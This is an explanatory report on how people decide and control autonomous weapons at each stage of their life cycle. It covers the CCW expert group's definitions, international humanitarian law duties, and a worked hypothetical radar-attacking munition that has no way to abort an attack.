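# Human Involvement Across the Life Cycle of Autonomous Weapons

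## What an autonomous weapon is and what the law asks of its users

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Activating the weapon means switching it into the mode in which it can attack by itself, and engaging a target means using force against it. Navies have had such weapons for decades. The best known is the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it, according to the international lawyer Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). During an engagement, the gun detects the missile, evaluates the threat, tracks it, fires and checks whether the missile has been destroyed, all without input from the crew.

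People are involved with an autonomous weapon at many points, from the political decision to build it to the inquiry after it hits the wrong target. Governments and experts disagree about how much a person has to decide, and at which of those points. Much of that disagreement depends on which weapons count as autonomous and what the law already requires of the people who use them.

### The treaty and its expert group

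Most of the vocabulary comes from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted this treaty in 1980 to prohibit or restrict conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its specific rules are in attached protocols, which cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. No protocol covers autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a measure that all the others want, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* notes.

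In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which UN documents shorten to "GGE on LAWS" and this report calls the expert group. It is open to all CCW parties and signatories, as well as other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations, according to *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study by Blanchard and Goussac (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The delegates who negotiate the group's texts speak for their governments, so the word "experts" is a little misleading. The group, too, works by consensus.

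Between 2024 and 2026 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft set of elements for a possible future instrument, which its chair revised as talks progressed. The text is not binding. It is useful mainly because governments with very different interests could accept the wording, which is also why some of it is vague. The group adopted a final version in September 2026, and in November the CCW parties extended the talks by two years without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

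### Defining the weapon by what it does

This report uses the definition in the 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The *Rolling text* defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon integrated with other technology so that the system can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator" during those steps. The definition depends on what the system does, regardless of its shape or sophistication, and the system need not contain any artificial intelligence.

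The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses a very similar definition and explains how such weapons work. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* centres on the target profile, a generalised description of what the weapon should strike. The profile for a type of military vehicle might consist of its shape, infrared or radar signature, speed and direction. After activation, sensors measure heat, light, movement, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals, and the weapon applies force when the readings match the profile.

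Even a crude weapon like a mine meets this description. So do close-in guns such as Phalanx, active protection systems that intercept projectiles fired at a vehicle, and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors detect a target and then dive into it. A weapon does not qualify if it is autonomous only in some other function. For example, a missile may steer itself around a hill or stay locked on to a ship, but a person has still chosen the target.

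Two clauses in the December text clarify what the definition covers. Under one, a weapon is not excluded just because people can use it without killing anyone, for instance to destroy equipment. Under the other, which matters more for human involvement, a weapon is not excluded just because a human operator set the parameters of its targets.

Without that second clause, the category would be nearly empty. Sari reports the common working assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own target sets. A person specifies a class of target, such as enemy vehicles matching certain parameters, and the machine finds an instance of it. Sari points out that this makes the word "select" ambiguous. If selecting a target includes choosing the class, people and the machine do it together, and no existing weapon selects targets entirely by itself. If it means only picking out the particular vehicle,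 the machine does it alone, but the definition then leaves out a large human contribution. The clause on parameters fits the second reading better. On either reading, "without intervention by a human operator" refers only to the absence of human decisions between activation and strike, not to what people decided beforehand.

The expert group spent much of its last week on how specific the human choice of target must be before a weapon no longer counts as autonomous. On 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript, the chair put his understanding of the final wording on record. He said the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, whatever purpose its designers had in mind. On his reading, a system falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined a specific target or a specific group of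 targets, such as one particular formation, but is still covered if they have set only a category and the system determines which members of it to strike.

Three days earlier, in the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway's delegate had given examples based on the draft wording then under discussion. He considered an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate a specific target, and "that convoy" of tanks moving down "that road" a specific group. Enemy vehicles in general would be neither. The distinction is workable, but it is odd that the test depends on both what the weapon can do and how people use it in a given attack. The same munition could fall outside the definition when its crew sends it against a convoy they have identified, and inside it when they send it to find any tank in a valley.

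### Drones and targeting software

Press coverage often confuses autonomous weapons with two other things. The first is the remotely piloted drone. It may fly thousands of kilometres from its crew, but a person watches the video, chooses the target and releases the weapon. A drone is an autonomous weapon only if it can also identify, select and engage targets without its pilot. Some newer models can do this as well as be flown remotely.

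The second is decision-support software, which sorts intelligence data and recommends targets to human staff. It applies no force, so the ICRC leaves it outside its definition. Sari reasons from the same fact that an autonomous weapon is subject to the rules that govern weapons, whereas a decision-support system informs a decision that somebody else carries out. He also expects that, for some time, munitions will tend to handle only the last part of targeting, such as matching an object against a profile, because a headquarters can use far more data and computing power than a munition can carry.

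The distinction is legally sound but less reassuring in practice. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists human over-reliance on the output as a risk of decision-support software. A person who approves every recommendation after a glance formally makes each decision but may contribute very little to any of them.

### What the law requires, and of whom

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. Three of its rules matter most in this debate, and an imaginary case shows how they work. A commander wants to send a loitering munition against enemy armoured vehicles in a valley with one village in it.

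The first rule is distinction, which requires an attacker to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are also protected. The commander therefore needs good grounds to believe that the munition's profile will match tanks and not farm machinery. Tanks are an easier case because they are military objectives by nature, as are warships and military radars. Many other objects become military objectives only through use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops and then returns to purely civilian service before the strike. The bus looks the same in both uses, so a profile based on its appearance would still match it after its return to civilian service.

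Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Applying the rule means weighing a military gain against civilian lives, which are unlike things, in the circumstances of the moment. A tank may produce the same sensor readings in an open field as it does beside a village school, but attacking it can be lawful in the field and unlawful beside the school.

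The duty to take precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. Our commander might restrict the munition to the far end of the valley, launch it when the road is empty, and insist on a working way to abort.

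All these duties fall on people and on the states or armed groups they serve. The rolling text states that "IHL imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines," and adds that responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. For the same reason, the ICRC objects to describing a weapon as making a "decision". A person decides to launch the attack, and machine processes then carry out technical tasks within it. A person must also judge whether those processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful.

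Autonomous weapons make these duties harder to perform because their users know less about each strike. Someone who fires a rifle at a particular soldier knows the target, place and time, but the ICRC observes that someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike or exactly when and where it will happen. The ICRC concludes that the user has to assess in advance every strike the weapon could make across the whole area and period in which it is active, including foreseeable changes during that time. This is feasible for ten minutes over empty sea but close to impossible for a day over a town, so the ICRC wants tight limits on where and for how long such weapons operate.

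Sari disagrees, arguing that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects, which nobody can identify at activation. Part of the duty would therefore remain unfulfilled after launch. This would also affect proportionality, since one can weigh the harm of striking a target only after establishing that the target is lawful. Both sides accept that the law demands human judgement, but they disagree on whether a person can finish exercising it before activating the weapon.

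IHL also prohibits a weapon outright if it cannot be directed at a specific military objective or if its effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC thinks this rule would prohibit a weapon so opaque that its users cannot understand or predict its output, and would probably prohibit one whose behaviour changes through machine learning after the attack has begun.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a legal review of new weapons. When a state that has joined the Protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Some states, including the United States and Türkiye, have not joined, so Article 36 does not bind them as a treaty rule, though they may still review their weapons under national policy.

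### Degree and stage

A full description of human involvement in an autonomous weapon covers both how much a person decides and at what stage of the weapon's life cycle they decide it. How much a person decides can range from approving each strike to setting general limits in advance.

Two missions with the same loitering munition show why both are needed. On the first, the commander has watched a stretch of desert road all morning. She activates the munition there for ten minutes, with a target profile that fits one type of missile launcher and permission for one strike. On the second, she activates it for six hours over a whole district, with a profile that fits most military vehicles and no cap on the number of strikes it can trigger across a linked group. Nobody approves individual engagements on either mission, but she comes close to choosing the target herself only on the first.

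The usual labels do not capture this difference. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot strike until that person approves the target. A person is "on the loop" if the weapon can strike unaided while someone supervises and can step in to stop it. A person is "out of the loop" if the weapon strikes without such supervision. Strictly, the weapon operates autonomously only in the second and third arrangements, since in the first a person intervenes by approving the target. The ICRC reports that operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, with mines the major exception, so most current practice is "on the loop".

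All three labels describe whether someone can approve or veto a strike at the moment of use, and both of the commander's missions could carry the same label. The labels don't indicate whether engineers tested the munition against the vehicles it will encounter, or who wrote the profile. Even one weapon's label may change, since a crew can switch some guns from a mode that requires approval to one that does not.

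The expert group's December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" across the whole life cycle, and lists measures including limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements. People set most of those limits before launch. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, organises human involvement around certification, authority, restriction and accountability. At least certification and accountability lie mostly outside the attack itself. Some choices are made years earlier. In a notice for a SIPRI briefing, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), the organisers single out procurement as the phase in which states specify how operator and machine will interact. A decision made in that phase can leave an officer with a console that offers no way to narrow the search area.

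## The human decisions at each stage of a weapon's life

In 2018, Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian ambassador who then chaired the expert group, showed delegates a slide of the "touch points" between people and an autonomous weapon across its life cycle, known as the "sunrise slide". According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), he began with four: research and development, testing, deployment with command and control, and use, which includes aborting an attack. Some delegations wanted an earlier stage for national policy or the decision to buy a weapon, and a later one for assessing its use. They also discussed adding training to the deployment stage. The final list includes these additions and runs from 0 to 5, presumably because the original four were already numbered.

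### Three ways to divide up a weapon's life

The slide gave delegates an alternative to arguing about one decisive moment. Some of them thought that no single point of involvement could describe the human role, and warned against treating "human in the loop" as a complete solution. They also held that spreading control across several stages would not dilute responsibility, since people remain accountable at every stage. That is more a hope than an argument, because six groups that each made a small part of the decision may find it easy to blame one another. The slide also names the phases without specifying who decides in each one or what they decide.

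IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024) divides the life cycle more finely, into nine stages. This white paper, from the standards association of the engineers' professional body, is meant to identify the technical considerations behind legal compliance and help determine who is responsible at each point. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that researchers at the University of Southern Denmark compiled with 49 contributors from many disciplines, lists practices for each stage. In *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy* (2025), the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan urges the Pentagon to adopt nearly the same nine stages.

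In the IEEE framework, procurement and training each have their own stage, and "political and strategic considerations" come sixth, after training and just before operational command. This usefully corrects the slide, where politics appears only at the beginning. After a government decides to have a weapon, it must still decide, perhaps a decade later and under different leaders, whether to use it in a particular war.

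Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* sorts decisions by who makes them. Developers choose the training data, software and interface. Commanders authorise deployment and set the limits of the mission. Operators guide and observe the weapon, and end an attack that is going wrong. This scheme makes it easier to ask a particular person what they decided and what they knew at the time. However, it leaves out the minister who ordered the weapon, the official who bought it and the investigator who arrives afterwards.

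| Touchpoint in the 2018 diagram | Closest IEEE stages | Main actor in the three-part scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0. Political direction in the pre-development phase | Before system development | None |
| 1. Research and development | Research and development | Developers |
| No separate touchpoint | Procurement and acquisition | None |
| 2. Testing, evaluation and certification | Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Developers, then commanders for tests in the field |
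| 3. Deployment, training, command and control | Education, training and human-system integration; political and strategic considerations; operational-level command and control | Commanders |
| 4. Use and abort | Tactical employment | Operators |
| 5. Post-use assessment | Review, reuse and/or retire | None |

Hughes's (2020) doctoral thesis in law, *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, fills some of the gaps with four "layers of control" around the weapon: political, procurement, technical and tactical. He argues that if the people in every layer apply the law correctly, the weapon will have only the freedom that the law permits. The idea is attractive but demanding for people in the outer layers, who have to apply rules about particular attacks to attacks that nobody has yet planned.

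Any such table makes a weapon's life look like a fixed sequence of stages. Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, point out that engineers mean something close to that by "life cycle", while lawyers and social scientists tend to mean a continual back-and-forth between technology, institutions and people. They also warn that a list of stages can become a checklist that gives the appearance of responsible governance without preventing any harmful use. Looking at a specific weapon makes it easier to see which decisions have consequences.

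### A munition for attacking radars: from the order to the certificate

Suppose a country fears its neighbour's mobile anti-aircraft missiles. The missile crews need radar to aim, but they can keep it off until aircraft approach, switch it on for a few minutes, fire and drive away. A missile launched at the radar after the signal appears may arrive too late. The country's air force therefore wants a small armed drone that can circle for four hours, pick up the signal when it begins and dive at the source.

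This munition is imaginary, but the Israeli Harpy has worked roughly this way for decades. The long wait is useful to the air force, but it means everyone involved before launch is making decisions about a target that may not be there yet.

The defence minister decides first, on the advice of his generals. He sets the type of mission (attacking only air-defence radars), whether the munition may attack without a person's approval, how much risk of hitting the wrong thing the government will accept, and roughly what each munition may cost. The AutoPractices Project lists eleven practices for this stage, including setting risk thresholds, designing ways for people to intervene and deciding on trade-offs in how the interface presents information. It lists six for operational command and tactical use combined.

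A busy ministry might well leave the last two to the engineers. Dorsey and colleagues warn that people then make many of the important choices implicitly. The minister signs one requirement that the munition must work even if the enemy jams every radio frequency, and another that caps its price. Neither requirement covers calling off an attack. He can still change both simply by redrafting them, or cancel the project, but he can't specify which radar the munition will strike eleven years later or who will be standing next to it.

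The manufacturer's engineers turn the requirement into a target profile. A receiver measures the frequency and rhythm of radar pulses, and software compares them with a library of forty known radar types. In the last seconds of the dive, a camera checks whether the object below looks like a radar vehicle. Data scientists train the image-recognition software on photographs, mostly from the air force's desert exercises. As the Just Security essay notes, unrepresentative training data can lead a system to misidentify targets systematically, so choosing the photographs is a legal matter as well as a technical one.

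The engineers also set the error tolerance by choosing a threshold. The software scores each possible match between 0 and 1, and the munition attacks those that score above the threshold. At 0.95 it will miss many real radars, especially those under camouflage nets. At 0.7 it will hit more of them, along with a few weather radars and lorries carrying satellite dishes. With the same sensors and software, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. The minister may have approved a verbal description of acceptable risk, which an engineer then has to translate into a specific threshold.

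Engineers can later revise the library, threshold and training data through software updates, but they must change the hardware to alter the receiver's frequency range or the camera's sharpness. They also leave out the radio link between the munition and its crew, because it adds weight and cost and they expect jamming to defeat it. The crew's console therefore has no abort button. In 2018, some delegations told the expert group that hardware and software must allow an operator to exercise control while a weapon is operating. These engineers have ignored that advice while meeting every requirement the minister signed.

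Makers of self-driving cars define an "operational design domain", the set of conditions in which the car's automation should function. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), a paper on AI systems generally, proposes adding moral boundaries to this domain to mark where a system could operate but ought not to. The engineers have left such boundaries unspecified. They can easily write down that the munition's camera needs daylight, but that doesn't settle whether the munition should strike a radar parked outside a clinic. Someone has to provide for that case, for instance with a console on which users can draw exclusion zones, or leave it to people at a later stage.

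Procurement officers then sign the contract, which sets how many munitions the air force gets and who may edit the radar library. If only the manufacturer may edit it, a squadron that finds a harbour radar among the targets has to wait for an update. The AutoPractices Project recommends involving users at this stage to identify the level of human intervention they will need. A pilot or launch officer might have pointed out that the munition could not be aborted after launch. Adding a radio link would have required an expensive redesign, but the air force would not yet have had hundreds of finished munitions in storage.

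Test engineers, military lawyers and a certifying authority take part in testing. They fly the munition against real and dummy radars and count its errors, though how well these counts predict performance in war is a separate statistical problem. When a ship's navigation radar confuses the software, they restrict the munition to open country at least ten kilometres from any civilian port or airport. The lawyers attach the same limit to their review, and further tests could justify lifting it.

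The testers can restrict or reject the munition, but they can't give it a radio. Rejecting it would also be much harder now than cancelling it would have been for the minister, because the state has spent most of the development budget. The testers might not even notice the missing function, since checking that every button on the console works wouldn't reveal it. The AutoPractices Project recommends testing whether intended users have the information and the power to make lawful decisions. An officer who tried to stop an unlawful attack in such a trial would discover the problem immediately. It would be better to ask about a radio before formal development. Shanahan notes that US policy requires senior officials to review such weapons at that point and again before fielding.

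### From the training ground to the inquiry

The slide's third touchpoint covers people who may never meet, starting with the instructors who, over several months, shape what crews expect of the munition. Shanahan wants operators to know its limits, how it can fail, and how and when to intervene. He also wants militaries to assess people's readiness as carefully as the technology's, and never to use advanced AI weapons for the first time in combat. Training can teach a crew that the munition confuses certain radars, but the crew can intervene only if the munition has a control that lets them.

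When war breaks out, the cabinet decides whether to release the munitions. It forbids their use across one stretch of border for fear of drawing in a third country, an order it can reverse in an afternoon.

An air commander then plans an attack to clear a path for her aircraft. She authorises twelve munitions to operate for 90 minutes from 06:00, in an area of 20 by 30 kilometres, against two of the forty radar types in the library. Each munition has one warhead, so the number she launches also caps the number of strikes. She can change any of these limits until launch.

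Article 36, a campaign organisation named after the treaty provision on legal reviews, agrees with the ICRC that people should control where a weapon operates and for how long. Its *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* adds that they must understand the target profile, including what might trigger it by mistake. The commander sets the area and duration herself, but her understanding of the profile depends on what the engineers and testers have told her.

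She is also limited by the simple menu that a designer chose for the console years ago. She would like to draw a small exclusion zone around each of the three villages in her area, but the console accepts only a single rectangle with no holes in it. This makes her decision much harder, because she must leave the villages inside the rectangle, shrink it until it misses them and leave some radars free to fire at her pilots, or call off the attack.

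Shanahan insists that commanders must know whether and how they can recall, divert or neutralise a weapon after launch. They can't do any of these with this munition, and because she knows this, she has chosen 90 minutes instead of the full four hours.

The launch crew enters the coordinates, checks them and activates the attack mode. Until launch, the crew can delay, question the order or refuse. According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025), the crews of real loitering munitions are usually responsible for approving strikes, although some of these weapons appear capable of applying force without approval. This crew cannot approve the strike because the munition has no means of sending a request or receiving a reply.

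At 06:25, families leaving one of the villages stop their cars beside a parked radar vehicle whose radar is off. An operator sees them on video from a separate reconnaissance drone. At 06:40 the radar comes on, and the munition matches the signal and dives. The operator has had fifteen minutes' warning but has no way to stop the attack. In 2018 some delegations described control during use as both understanding the situation and being able to intervene when it changes, and this operator has only the first. The example doesn't show whether operators make good use of an abort button when they have one.

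Afterwards, commanders and investigators assess the strike. They can suspend the munition, reduce the area in which commanders may use it, correct the library, or order a radio link for the next production batch. They can't find out what score the software gave the target or what the camera saw, because the munition had no means of transmitting that information. The AutoPractices Project recommends collecting data during use, as an aircraft's black box does. Leaving out the radio to save money has also made it harder to investigate the strike and establish who should answer for it.

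### How much an early choice binds later ones

Real weapons differ in the same way. Delegates in 2018 heard about an anti-tank artillery system in which a person's control ends once they choose the target area. Each shell releases two smaller munitions, whose heat and radar sensors can scan a circle 200 metres across. Each munition fires a metal slug at a target if it detects one and otherwise self-destructs. Nobody can stop the munitions after release. Delegates also heard about a naval mine-clearing system. Its underwater vehicles find mines and its neutralisers disarm them autonomously, but an operator on a mother ship can abort the mission.

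The anti-tank system had passed legal reviews in two states and been in service for fifteen years, so a missing abort function evidently doesn't make a weapon unlawful by itself. Its presenter argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead. The small search area probably matters too, since the weapon is less likely to encounter something unexpected there. The commander's rectangle covers 600 square kilometres, roughly 19,000 times the area that one of those sensors scans. She can partly compensate for the missing abort function by choosing a smaller area and a shorter time, but if she reduces them enough to match the shell, she has little reason to use a munition that circles and waits.

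How firmly a choice binds later users depends largely on how hard it is to undo. A commander can change an order in minutes. A new radar library may take weeks, and a new round of certification may take months. Adding a radio means modifying or replacing every munition. Ranking decisions only by their place in the life cycle is therefore a little misleading. The 0.95 threshold and the missing radio both date from research and development, but an update can change the threshold even during a war.

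The engineers had respectable reasons for leaving out the radio. An enemy can jam a link, and may be able to hack it or use its signals to locate the crew. Even with a link, the operator might have pressed the abort button at 06:30 and got no response. Delegations in 2018 said that some communication with a weapon must remain, even if intermittent. The group as a whole agreed only that responsibility "could extend" to intervention in a weapon's operation where this was possible or feasible. Almost any designer could satisfy that wording by showing that a link was impractical. Without a radio, later users have no chance to intervene in any attack, even when the enemy isn't jamming.

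The engineers should at least have recorded their reasoning. Dorsey and colleagues recommend keeping documentation from the planning stage onwards, so that people can trace decisions through testing and into operations. If the engineers had written down that they left out the link because they expected heavy jamming, a commander facing an enemy with little jamming equipment could have seen that the reason no longer applied and asked for a different version. Incident reports would also carry information back to the engineers. Dorsey and colleagues have this sort of loop in mind when they reject a purely linear picture of the life cycle.

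### Whether control is greatest at the start

Many readers of these schemes will conclude that human control starts high and declines as the weapon approaches use. An essay from the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, explicitly argues that people have most control during political decision-making and early research, and that an autonomous weapon is most autonomous when in use. It also argues that anyone who looks only at the time of use will often struggle to establish who was responsible for a failure.

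The radar example supports much of this. The minister could have secured an abort function with one sentence, while the crew had no way to obtain one. The Just Security essay similarly concludes that operators in some ways have the least control of anyone involved, and that a commander's advance limits can have more effect than a last-minute intervention. Early choices also apply to every later attack, since every munition repeats what the engineers got right or wrong in the profile. An underwater vessel under development in 2018 would compare sonar readings with a register of ships and hold back or divert its torpedoes if it detected a civilian vessel. Early decisions by a few people could in this way protect civilian crews for decades.

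However, the claim conflates the power to shape a weapon with the knowledge needed to judge an attack. The AutoPractices Project separates them in its definition of human agency, which requires that a person can understand and reasonably foresee a system's effects in the relevant context, decide on a suitable response in time, and act in a way that affects the system's use. The minister had great power to act but almost no ability to foresee the cars beside the radar, while the operator could foresee them but had almost no power to act. The commander knew the terrain, the hour and roughly where the enemy was, and she could still change the plan. If control over an attack requires both knowledge and power, then in this example it was greatest in the last minutes before launch.

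Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offer another way to test the claim. They adopt a condition called "tracking", which requires a system's behaviour to change with the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. The munition's behaviour changes with the rhythm of a radar pulse and the outline of a vehicle, but not when families stop nearby, which might be a human attacker's strongest reason to wait. Designers can build in reasons that they anticipate and that sensors can measure, as with the ship register. Any other reason has to come from someone who learns of it later and can still act on it.

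Article 36's *Letter to the UK government* raises a version of this problem. It accepts that people should be involved throughout a weapon's life, but raises the concern that the British approach may put too much weight on early research and development. The UK government says its accountability measures run from concept and initial development, through legal assessment and acceptance into service, to the decision to deploy within rules of engagement. These measures extend well beyond research, and the government also considers it essential that people can exercise judgement over a system's outcomes. Still, all of the listed stages could be complete before the families stop their cars.

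Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) make a similar complaint about a Dutch proposal that located meaningful human control in commanders' planning of an attack. They call it overly permissive. More broadly, they object to any single formula for all weapons and uses, and this objection applies equally to the rule that control is greatest at the start. For the anti-tank shell, the last useful human decision is the choice of a small target area, shortly before impact. The operator of the mine-clearing system can still intervene late in the mission. For the radar-attacking munition, the last useful decision comes at 06:00, up to an hour and a half before a strike. With a working radio link, it could have come as late as 06:40, when the operator already knew about the cars, but only the minister and the engineers could have given him that link.

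## The view that people must keep control over the effects of each attack

In the radar example, the operator spent fifteen minutes watching families gather beside the target but could not stop the attack. Many governments, the ICRC and the main campaign groups would probably call that a failure of control, even if the minister, engineers and testers had done their work carefully. They accept that people shape a weapon at every stage of its life. But rules such as proportionality apply to particular attacks, so in their view someone must be able to judge each attack and control the weapon's effects accordingly.

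### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013, when it began calling for international law to require such control over individual attacks. The phrase appealed even to governments that had no interest in banning autonomous weapons, because it was easy to understand and nobody had yet said exactly what it committed them to. It also let diplomats avoid the question of where automation ends and autonomy begins by asking instead how much control people should have over any weapon.

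Heather Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), tried to supply the missing content. She wrote this briefing paper for CCW delegates with Richard Moyes of Article 36. They start from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. They add that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, doesn't have control in any substantive sense. Having a person "in the loop" is therefore not enough for them. They propose four components:

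- The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. It should degrade safely when it malfunctions, and its users should be able to find out why it acted as it did.
- The user should have accurate information about the outcome they want, how the weapon works and the surroundings in which it will operate.
- A person should start the process while the information behind that decision is still relevant, and there should be a capacity for timely intervention afterwards.
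- Identifiable people should be accountable to a certain standard, and should know in advance that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

The third component is less demanding than it sounds. Roff and Moyes allow the intervention to come from a person or from another system or process, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. A ship's missile defence could meet this requirement, and perhaps a munition whose only safeguard is a second piece of software could too.

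Roff and Moyes's scheme, like the sunrise slide, covers the time before, during and after use, but they don't let control at one stage make up for its absence at another. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and they infer that its drafters wanted people to exercise judgement attack by attack. They conclude that control must exist at the tactical level, the lowest at which someone has to make a legal judgement. A general's order to clear a region of enemy armour would not meet this requirement, and a weapon would need a new human order before moving from one attack to the next.

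Proponents of this view worry that autonomy will stretch the meaning of "attack". Suppose a weapon can search a province for targets for a week, and the state using it calls the whole week one attack. A commander could then make a single legal judgement at the start, knowing almost nothing about the circumstances of any strike, and still claim to have followed the law. They therefore think that requiring autonomous weapons to comply with existing law isn't enough.

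This is a good argument, but it depends on how large a single attack can be, which nobody has established. Roff and Moyes concede that one attack can include several uses of force against several objects, and that the permissible distance and time between them are open questions. A commander who activates a munition for six hours over a whole district could call it one attack. Roff and Moyes would presumably count several, and the treaty contains no number that would settle the matter. Much of the later diplomacy about limits on area, duration and strikes is an attempt to make up for that omission.

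### The ICRC's position

According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegate told the expert group on 1 September 2026 that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon system itself. The ICRC derives this requirement from existing rules, under which users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons, and does not regard it as a new standard.

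A gunner can't control an artillery shell in flight, but he can foresee roughly where it will land, aim it at a military objective and choose one whose blast will stay within a certain radius. By the same reasoning, someone may use an autonomous weapon that they can't steer if they know enough about the target, the area and the period of use to foresee and limit its effects. Even a weapon whose operator has a live video feed and an abort button fails the ICRC's test if nobody can foresee what it will strike in the seconds before the operator reacts.

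The ICRC wants states to prohibit the autonomous weapons that are hardest to control and restrict the rest. In its written submission to the September session, it asked governments to keep the draft's prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law requires. It also proposed two additions.

One proposed rule would ban developing or using any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, since it might strike civilians, or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering.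 It also expects the weapons to spread. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary, and armed groups or criminals might acquire and modify them.

The other addition would limit the remaining weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, which would exclude objects like the troop-carrying bus. Earlier versions of the rolling text contained this limit, but the draft before the September session did not.

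The ICRC says that these two additions would go beyond existing IHL, so a government can accept everything else it says about controlling effects and still reject the additions as new policy. After the CCW's review conference in November 2026, the ICRC again called for a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

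For weapons outside the bans, the draft listed control measures. A person would assess the legal obligations within a responsible chain of command, users could limit the scale, targets, duration and area of an operation, only a person could authorise substantial changes to the mission's parameters, and users could deactivate the weapon in time. The ICRC's delegate called these measures a minimum and said that all are required, even if the details vary. The delegate added that they are already very general, with no maximum area or period, so making them optional would leave almost nothing.

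The radar-attacking munition shows why these measures matter. It would satisfy both of the ICRC's proposed additions, because it attacks only military radars and its profile describes pulses and a vehicle, not people, but the families beside the radar would be in just as much danger. Because the munition has no radio, it would have difficulty meeting the measure on deactivation unless states accepted an automatic cut-out after a set time.

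### Care and capacity

Several governments made a related point on the same day. The chair had proposed a sentence under which people exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine, from the anticipated effects of an attack, that using the weapon will comply with IHL. Most governments that wanted strong human control could accept "indirectly", although Sri Lanka called it a loophole and wanted control in real time. They were more troubled by the phrase "provided they determine".

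In the United Nations record of that afternoon, Pakistan's delegate explained why. Read literally, the sentence would let a state satisfy the requirement by making a good-faith determination before launch, regardless of whether it could constrain the weapon afterwards. The determination would then replace control, when it should be the reason for exercising control. He distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. If the rule requires only care, a diligent commander has met it no matter what the weapon can do.

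Two commanders might study the same maps, question the same intelligence officer and choose the same hour for an attack. One has a munition that accepts exclusion zones around villages and responds to a recall signal. The other has the radar munition, with its single rectangle and no radio. Both have taken equal care, but only the first can do much with what she has learned. A rule that required only care would treat them alike and give the manufacturer no reason to improve the second munition. If the rule instead required the capacity to control an attack, it would bind the people who specify, design and buy weapons, because a commander can't add a recall signal just before an attack. The demand for control over each attack therefore also makes the earlier stages of the life cycle more important.

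Ireland offered replacement wording that morning, according to the United Nations transcript. Under this wording, control may be direct or indirect, and constant direct control is unnecessary. In either case, people would have to retain the judgement needed to determine that the weapon's effects will comply with IHL in the circumstances of use, and the ability to act on that judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Ireland's main concern was that the longer a weapon operates by itself, the more time separates the original judgement from the use of force, and the less that judgement is worth. Austria refused any wording that implied a one-off authorisation was sufficient, and wanted the text to mention changing circumstances and the presence of civilians. Switzerland, New Zealand and Brazil shared the concern that a prior assessment might be taken as enough.

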